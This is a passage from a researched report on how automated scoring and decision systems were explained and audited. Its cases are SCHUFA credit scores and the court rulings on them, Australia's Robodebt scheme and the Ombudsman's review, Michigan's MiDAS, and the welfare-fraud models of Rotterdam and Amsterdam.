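The CJEU instead required the bureau to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because a person could not readily understand either. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the bureau from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the bureau could tell an applicant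 that she would have passed if she had held her bank account for three years instead of one.

Such an answer helps someone correct an error or decide what to do next, but it does not show that the bureau has described its model truthfully, which was the Vienna court's main worry. The CJEU did hold that if CK's real profile differed from the one she was shown, the bureau must explain how it reached the real one.

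A bureau that wants to protect a trade secret must now give the information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see and whether some details stay secret. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

### Proving that the score mattered

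German courts disagreed about how much an applicant had to prove. The regional court in Bayreuth held in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* that an explanation must cover which data affected the result, how, and with what weight. The higher regional court in Munich was stricter about a demand to stop automated scoring, and said in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* that the claimant must show specifically that a company had relied wholly or mainly on the score.

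The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed the problem of proof on 21 October 2026 in a case described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026). In 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given companies about him over the previous year. The scores sent to one bank put his estimated chance of meeting his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they varied.

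The judges held that an applicant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. SCHUFA cannot do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The ruling deals with much of what the CJEU left open in 2023.

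The court also found that SCHUFA's letter would be inadequate if the scores counted as automated decisions. In the letter, SCHUFA graded each type of data on a scale from "++" downwards. It would have to explain how it arrived at the grades, how it weighted the types of data against one another, and any obvious puzzles, such as why the scores varied so widely.

SCHUFA nonetheless won its appeal. The lower court in Dresden had ordered it to explain the scores whether or not they had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to this explanation only if a company has turned them down or otherwise disadvantaged them because of a score, and it sent this case and three similar ones back to be heard again. Hubrig objects that the ruling turns a right to know how one is being assessed into a way of limiting damage afterwards. Her criticism has force, because someone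 about to look for a flat would benefit most from finding a mistake before applying. The GDPR still entitles everyone to see their stored data and have errors corrected, but not to learn how each item affects their score.

The court also ruled that the right of access does not cover whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. An individual can therefore learn why SCHUFA scored them badly without learning how often such scores are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often for some groups. The Upstart monitor examined such questions using data on thousands of borrowers, which no single applicant has.

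### A simpler score that no court ordered

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that it uses 12 criteria, down from about 100 in the previous score. The criteria include missed payments, how long the person has had a bank account or credit card, and recent instalment loans. The score runs from 100 to 999, and higher is better. People can look it up free of charge and, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, calculate it themselves.

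The judgments required none of this. The CJEU interpreted the law for the courts in Wiesbaden and Vienna, and its ruling on explanations concerned a different company. SCHUFA could have kept 100 criteria and sent better explanations to the people entitled to them. It chose to explain the score to everyone, including people no company had refused, which is more than the Federal Court of Justice later required. SCHUFA presents its online account as part of its own effort to become more transparent. The judgments probably made a simpler score more attractive, since 12 criteria are much easier to explain than 100, but the public record does not show how much the judgments influenced SCHUFA's decision.

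The new score also lets applicants and lenders see the same number. SCHUFA used to give people a "base score" that, it told the court, it never sent to companies. The new score replaces both the base score and six industry scores for banks, shops and telecommunications companies.

That only works once the lender has switched to the new score. SCHUFA had planned to launch it in late 2025 but postponed it because few companies were using it, according to press coverage republished by BIIA, a business information trade group. According to an undated page on SCHUFA's website, around 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores had adopted the new one, as had eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected around half of all customers, but only 25 of the largest 100, to have done so by the end of 2026. Bank safety rules also slow the move to a score that applicants can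 understand, because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they change scores.

Reporters at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found in September 2026 that SCHUFA also offers other assessments, some of them more complex, including a separate mortgage score. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) called them invisible scores and said consumer advocates were disappointed. SCHUFA denied being less transparent than it claimed (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026).

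The 12-criteria score may be as clear as SCHUFA promises, but an applicant could see a good score in the app while a bank refuses her because of an older or more specialised one. CK was in much the same position in Austria. Under the 2025 judgment, the bureau has to explain the assessment that the company relied on, so the legal right to an explanation covers cases that the voluntary disclosure misses.

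### The new German law

Parliament did require changes to the score itself. On 17 April 2026 it passed a consumer credit act that also replaced the scoring rules in section 31 with a new section 37a from 20 November, as Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports. Section 31 prohibited scores calculated exclusively from address data, while section 37a prohibits any use of address data, age, sex, names or account movements in scores, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026).

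Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, had objected to the absolute ban on address and account data, arguing that it would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and work against consumers. Someone who has just moved to Germany, for instance, might want a lender to count their regular salary when they have no credit history there. But a ban on an input is simple to check, whereas the Upstart monitor needed elaborate tests to judge whether permitted inputs were acting as proxies. The ban does not remove the need for such tests, because the remaining data may still correlate with age or neighbourhood.

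Germany's data protection authorities set out their reading of section 37a on 26 November, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). Section 37a provides an exception to the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions, which section 31 may never have done. It does not by itself make the use of personal data lawful, so a bureau still needs one of the GDPR's general grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. When a bureau weighs those interests, the authorities expect it to take the restrictions in section 37a into account even if the score does not lead to an automated decision, for example because a bank has added a human reviewer.

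The same day, the authorities declared it generally unlawful for a shop to check a customer's credit before the customer has chosen a payment method that carries a risk of default. They also told credit bureaus to design their products so that, as far as possible, shops cannot make unlawful queries. The provider thus has to help prevent misuse by its deployers, as well as explain the scores it sends them.

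## Robodebt: an early official review that left an unlawful welfare system running

SCHUFA's applicants had to go to court to learn how the company had scored them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had much better access when he reviewed Australia's Robodebt scheme. He investigates complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. In early 2017 his staff visited the welfare department, questioned officials and studied the system's rules. He recommended improvements, but until late 2019 the department kept demanding money that many people did not owe.

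The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits service. The system calculated debts and billed people for them, as well as selecting whom to investigate, which is all a welfare risk score is used for.

### Dividing a year's wages by 26

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually has only an annual wage figure from each employer. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn (2017), describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS) dealt with this mismatch before automation. Comparing tax records with claimants' reports produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest. They asked the claimant for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from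 the employer. They could spread the annual figure evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding out what the person had earned each fortnight.

The new system made this last resort routine. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those months. Her employer's tax record shows the A$26,000 she earned but wrongly lists her as employed for the whole year.

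| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings she appears to have hidden | None, as she was not claiming | A$1,000 |

If a hypothetical benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$6,500, although she was entitled to all the benefits she received. A 10% "recovery fee" could add another A$650.

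Averaging can also help the claimant. Someone who hid A$2,000 of earnings in a single fortnight would seem to have hidden much less. Overestimated and underestimated debts might partly cancel out in the government's accounts, but that would not help a claimant billed for money she did not owe.

The system spread wages over the dates that employers reported, so it would have found no debt if her employer had given the right leaving date. But those dates were often misleading. Glenn gave the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday and whose employer reports one continuous job. Casual workers with irregular shifts could get a false debt even when the dates were correct.

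### Who had to prove what

In July 2015, DHS staff stopped asking employers for wage records. They first worked through 100,000 cases by hand this way, and DHS automated much of the work in 2016. DHS expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, compared with 20,000 a year under the old process. Most of the efficiency came from making claimants do work that officers had done.

Claimants got a letter giving them 21 days to confirm or correct the tax office's figures online. If they didn't reply, even after a reminder, the system averaged their income and issued a debt. Some letters went to addresses people had left years earlier. The wages dated back as far as 2010, but the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. DHS's website had at first told claimants to keep their records for six months.

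People who replied to the letter could also be given debts they did not owe. It asked them to "confirm" their income, and the annual total was often correct. A casual security guard, whom Glenn called Mr S, accepted the total and received a debt of A$3,777.43, which DHS reduced to zero after he gave more detail. Another complainant, Ms H, was billed A$5,874.53 for a year in which she had left her job in November. Staff told her to get payslips from the business, which had since changed owners several times. Centrelink had already confirmed her leaving date with that employer in December 2010, and the note was still on her file. DHS did not cancel the debt until January 2017.

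Before 2015, an officer who suspected an overpayment had to look for evidence of it. Under Robodebt, the department held claimants liable for its estimate of the overpayment unless they could disprove it.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia. Glenn opened an investigation in January 2017 and published his report in April. His access included site visits, briefings, internal documents and the rules programmed into the system, and he thanked DHS for its cooperation.

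He was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the A$6,500 debt in the example is accurate too. The arithmetic is correct, and the only error is the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

About 20% of the people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy. Critics called this an error rate. Glenn disagreed, arguing that it was reasonable to ask about a discrepancy and that the manual process had produced a similar share, between 17% and 26% from 2007 to 2010.

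That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because officers had investigated the riskiest cases and the new system dealt largely with those left over. More of these people should therefore have owed nothing, a possibility Glenn acknowledged in a footnote. If the share owing nothing stayed the same, averaging may have turned innocent discrepancies into debts. The 20% also excludes people who owed nothing but never replied, since DHS recorded them as debtors. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted DHS after the first letter.

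Glenn rightly asked whether DHS had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and it had not. He suggested that DHS test a "sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had not responded, and reconsider who should bear the risk when information was incomplete.

His eight formal recommendations were milder. DHS should:

- reassess some of the automatic recovery fees
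- explain averaging in its letters and on screen
- help people get wage records when they could not reasonably do so themselves
- improve its helpline and staff training
- give more vulnerable people help from staff, and telephone those who did not reply
- evaluate the system, and consider how to reduce the risk of collecting too much, before expanding it

None of them required DHS to stop averaging or to get an independent opinion on whether it was legal.

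### What the departments told him and held back

A second department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for benefits policy. Its lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law did not support calculating debts from averaged income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) uses emails and testimony to trace what happened to that advice when the Ombudsman started asking questions.

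On 18 January 2017, two days after officials first met the Ombudsman's staff, DSS asked one of its lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. She said it was, but added that she was advising in general terms and didn't know what information DHS was using. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that her advice was wrong and that pressure on her had influenced it.

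On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice, past or present, that DSS had received about averaging. DSS's lawyers thought the request plainly covered both pieces of advice, and staff drafted a reply enclosing both. On 23 February, a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, approved a reply that contained only the new advice.

The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the Department of Social Services (DSS) had not sent its 2014 legal advice. They already had a 2015 ministerial briefing which mentioned that DSS thought the scheme would need a change in the law, and the next day they asked to see the advice. This time DSS sent it, but said that the proposal had since changed and that averaging was now only a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false, and that DSS had deliberately withheld the instructions given to its lawyers in 2014, which showed that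 the lawyers had been considering essentially the same scheme.

Meanwhile, DHS was trying to influence the report. When the Ombudsman's office sent an outline for comment, one DHS official told colleagues it was a chance to "effectively co-write the report", since the investigators were short of time and might copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Commenting on drafts is normal, and Upstart could do it too, but its monitor had years to work, while the Ombudsman planned a preliminary report within about a month.

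In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against a DHS manager, Mark Withnell, for misleading DSS while the scheme was being prepared in 2015. It cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

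### Why the review did not stop the scheme

The Ombudsman's office presented its work as a success at the time. Its announcement of the report pointed to problems with usability, transparency and planning, and credited DHS with positive changes made in response to its feedback (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017). A follow-up found "significant progress" on all eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). But the Royal Commission later heard evidence, including from the senior assistant Ombudsman Louise Macleod, that officials had withheld key documents (The New Daily, *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman*, 2023).

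The Royal Commission did not accept this as a full excuse. The Canberra Times reported that the commission found Glenn should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness, and that he had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by not seeking or recommending outside legal advice. The omissions and lack of clarity in his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

The officials' deception mattered, but Glenn's own report supports the criticism. It explains that the law requires income to be assessed each fortnight and that annual tax data lack the detail to do this. It quotes DHS guidelines warning that averages may be wrong and that a debt needs evidence. It also records that DHS no longer asked employers for wage records, which contradicts the claim that averaging was a last resort. By March the office had two pieces of legal advice that seemed to conflict, and it could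 have asked an outside lawyer which was right.

The report's wording made things worse. In a passage about items such as leave pay and allowances, Glenn wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission later summarised him as concluding that the whole system complied with the law. DHS had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the report came out.

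The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman, and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with any department under investigation. It also said the government should consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and should make the rules behind those decisions available to independent experts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman have been implemented.

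### The route through the tribunal and the courts

In March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that debts raised under Robodebt were not legally enforceable, a conclusion Glenn avoided. The tribunal was an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and people could challenge their debts there. Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, made the ruling, his first on Robodebt. The Canberra Times describes him as one of the scheme's loudest critics.

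Many similar rulings followed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but DHS continued averaging. Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, so DHS could accept the loss, recalculate that person's debt and carry on with everyone else's. DHS did not appeal. An appeal would have risked a decision by a higher body that DHS could not limit to one case.

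The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other claimants and their lawyers had little chance of finding them. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews at DHS admitted she had never read one of the most significant rulings. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important rulings of this kind and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

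The scheme ended once a challenge reached the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. That November the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose debt was based on averaged income, and the court declared the debt unlawful. The government then stopped raising debts solely from averages, cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

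### Refunds and compensation

Counts of the people affected vary. The prime minister's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese), refers to more than 500,000 victims, while the minister for government services put the number at 433,000. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from a smaller group, the 381,000 people who had paid. The cancelled debts totalled A$1.76 billion, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*.

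The harm went beyond money. The Royal Commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan (Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026)).

In November 2020 the government settled a first class action, agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Royal Commission's findings led to a 2024 appeal that challenged this settlement and added new claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

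The Federal Court approved the new robodebt class action settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost 12 years after the automated system's full launch.

### MiDAS: checking the decisions themselves

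Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake but later reviewed it differently. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without anyone checking the accusations. The penalties included taking money from wages and tax refunds.

In August 2017 the agency announced that it had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud findings, reversed about 44,000 (70%), and was refunding $20.8 million (WKAR, 2017). For findings that no human had reviewed, the state acknowledged a higher error rate of 93%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85% for the whole review, but that figure does not match the state's counts and probably also describes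 only fully automated cases.

Human involvement was a weak safeguard. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on about 28,000 further cases, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year.

Compensation beyond the refunds took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). The settlement covered only about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). A 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court had reduced the number who could claim.

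### The tests that nobody ran

Glenn could have measured how often averaging produced a false debt. A random sample of 400 debts would have been enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share were too high. DHS had the legal power to get the wage records from employers, including for people who had never replied.

DHS could have run a cheaper test using the fortnightly payroll data it already held from years of manual investigations. It could have averaged the annual totals in those old cases and compared the resulting debts with the ones its officers had calculated from real wages. The old cases were riskier than the new ones, so the test would not have given an exact error rate for the new system, but it would have shown how far debts based on averages could be from the correct amounts.

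The Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up was a second opportunity to address averaging, which the tribunal had been ruling against for two years. But the Ombudsman judged the departments against the eight recommendations of 2017, so they could make good progress on those while still using an unlawful method.

Michigan's review tested individual decisions, so it produced an error rate, which Australia's did not. But the agency was checking its own work, and the 62,000 cases covered only people who had not appealed. The agency could have had independent reviewers recheck a sample of the roughly 18,000 fraud findings it upheld (30%), or compared its decisions with the outcomes for people who did appeal. Either would have helped show whether the upheld findings were correct.

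## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: testing a welfare-fraud model and trying to build a fairer one

Before relying on a new fraud model, Rotterdam ran a test that Australia's welfare department had skipped. The city investigated a random group of benefit recipients alongside a group with high risk scores, without telling the investigators who was in which group. The results were modestly encouraging, and the city used the model until 2021. Auditors and journalists later found problems that this test could not have detected. Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by building a fairer model, but abandoned it after a pilot on real applications.

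### How Rotterdam scored people on benefits

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score each of them between 0 and 1 for the risk that they were breaking the benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that later obtained the model, counted 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED, 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Some of these were comment fields, where any comment counted as 1 and a blank as 0, so praising someone's motivation changed the score by the same amount as criticising it.

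The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer determines a number. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines all 500 numbers into the person's score. Because men and women can follow different branches, having children might raise a woman's score much more than a man's.

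Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that the city investigated up to 6,000 people a year in total and used the model to choose at most a third of them. Officials chose others at random or by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood.

Some investigations involved only a check of bank statements, while others included a home visit. Staff made the final decision on cutting benefits, but an investigation could be an ordeal even if they found nothing. Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill, came under investigation in 2021 because of her score. She said she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and that the city took more than five months to close the case.

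### The blind trial of 2017

The City of Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) describes the early test, in which investigators examined 151 people chosen from the 1,000 highest scorers and 101 chosen at random from everyone on benefits.

| Result of the investigation | High scorers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended, money reclaimed, or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |
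| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The project team concluded that the model worked. It was clearly better than chance at finding benefits that the city would end. The overall difference of about 10 percentage points is much less certain, because the groups were so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from -2 to 22. The model was no better than chance at finding people who owed money.

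The high scorers' average age was 35, compared with 46 for all recipients. The city had already investigated all of them, compared with 41% of recipients overall. High scorers were also more likely to leave benefits for work or study before anyone could investigate them (8%, compared with 3% of the random group). The team suspected that the model was partly picking out people who would soon have left welfare anyway.

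The trial measured how often investigators found something, but did not check whether the model wrongly picked out women more or less often than men, or people with poor Dutch more or less often than people with good Dutch. The city also retrained the model every year, so the trial tested a version that the city soon replaced.

### The audit and the suspension

Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's algorithms in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), published in April 2021. It is separate from the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national office that published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Rotterdam auditors could not trace how the fraud model's developers had made their ethical choices. They warned that low literacy might be acting as a proxy, and that people called in for an investigation could not find out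 what part the model had played. They also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

Days later, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to halt the scoring until it was clear whether it could be lawful. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. That July it drew up a plan to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (City of Rotterdam, 2021), and it suspended the model later in the year.

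The city told Lighthouse that it had suspended the model because its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times. The model's code contained a script for checking whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scorers. The city said it had never run that script, though it had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. But the alderman Richard Moti had publicly told a Dutch broadcaster that there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center.

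The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse with forcing the suspension, but by then the model had been out of use for more than a year. The journalists instead showed in detail how it had worked.

### How journalists reconstructed the model

Lighthouse sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, according to its summary, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. It also supplied the list of inputs, its evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. After a year of negotiation, and facing a possible court case, it handed over the trained model.

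The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. When the journalists opened the file behind the charts, they found 12,707 individual records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked Lighthouse to delete them. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that the public got a full picture of the model only six years after the city began using it, and only because of a clerical mistake.

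With the model and the records, Lighthouse could change one trait at a time. To test the effect of sex, it made two copies of the records, marked everyone in one copy as male and everyone in the other as female, and ran both through the model. It then compared how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%. Some inputs depended on each other and had to change together. For example, a record could not list someone as having both no children and two children. Lighthouse found more than 130 such dependencies.

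| Change made to everyone's record | Effect on the chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times as high |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as high |
| Mother with money problems, instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times as high |
| Migrant mother, instead of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times as high |

Being young raised scores more than any other trait. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing the data so that everyone had one child raised the number of high scores by only 9%. Most of the gap therefore came from traits that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a long relationship.

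Small effects could add up. Lighthouse and WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk. Changing the person's sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children raised it by another 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The resulting profile, a single mother struggling to pay her bills, ranked 28,717th, within the riskiest tenth, which began at 27,000. The ranks are approximate because Lighthouse had to simulate the 30,000 scores from their average and spread.

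These results apply to the version in use in 2020 and 2021. Earlier versions may have treated women differently. In the 2017 trial, women made up 53% of all recipients but 44% of the high scorers who were investigated.

According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, often by mistake, so the model was probably right about roughly 32% of the people it selected, and investigators would have found nothing wrong with the other 68%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That description is fair for the ranking as a whole, which barely improved on chance, but a little harsh for the top of the ranking.

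### Learning from people already under suspicion

The model's training data contained only people the city had investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The training data also included just 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Youth was the most influential trait in the model, yet it was among the traits with the least data.

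The way the city chose people to investigate could create a false pattern in the training data. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women on benefits have made an error. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 20 errors. It investigates 100 women after tips from neighbours, which are right half the time, and finds 50. A model trained on these 200 cases will treat women as two and a half times as risky as men, although both groups have the same error rate. If officials then use its scores to choose whom to investigate, they will check more women, so they will find more errors among women and add those cases to the next year's training data.

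Upstart's data had the opposite gap, since they covered only people the lender had approved. Some of Rotterdam's training cases came from random checks, which do not have this problem, but Lighthouse could not tell which ones.

Lighthouse also did not get the results of the investigations, which the city had but declined to share. Without them, it could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether women had broken the rules more often or whether the model was wrong about them more often.

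*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out advice from a committee convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit. The committee thought cities could use risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, and recommended combining it with random checks to break the feedback loop. It would allow age and missed appointments as inputs, but not sex, postcode, literacy or visits to a psychologist. It considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people the model selected.

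### Smart Check

Amsterdam had started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker there reviews each new benefits application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

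The developers used an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested it.

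The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and obtained approval from its data protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but carried on.

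Like Rotterdam's model, Smart Check had weak training data. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Four ways to measure a wrongful flag

The city then had to decide what a fair model would be. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original version.

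| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that investigators had judged 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this dataset worth investigating, and 47% of the Dutch ones. As long as these rates differ, the measures cannot all be equal across the two groups. For example, the second row is the third row multiplied by the share of applicants who needed no investigation. If that share differs between the groups, equalising one row makes the other unequal, unless the model never flags anyone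 wrongly.

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but the measure is only accurate if the investigators' judgements were right. If they were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of those counted as correctly flagged were really false positives.

### Correcting the bias by reweighting

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city measured its caseworkers' errors the same way, which is rarely done, and found that they were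 more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups have about 50 labelled cases. They would swap these weights for the remaining applicants, so that those also total about 50 in each group. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so training is less likely to make the model rely on inputs that stand in for nationality.

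This worked on the city's chosen measure, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags had also grown.

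### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the flags led to real investigations, and the bias changed direction.

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model before the pilot | About equal | Men |
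| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

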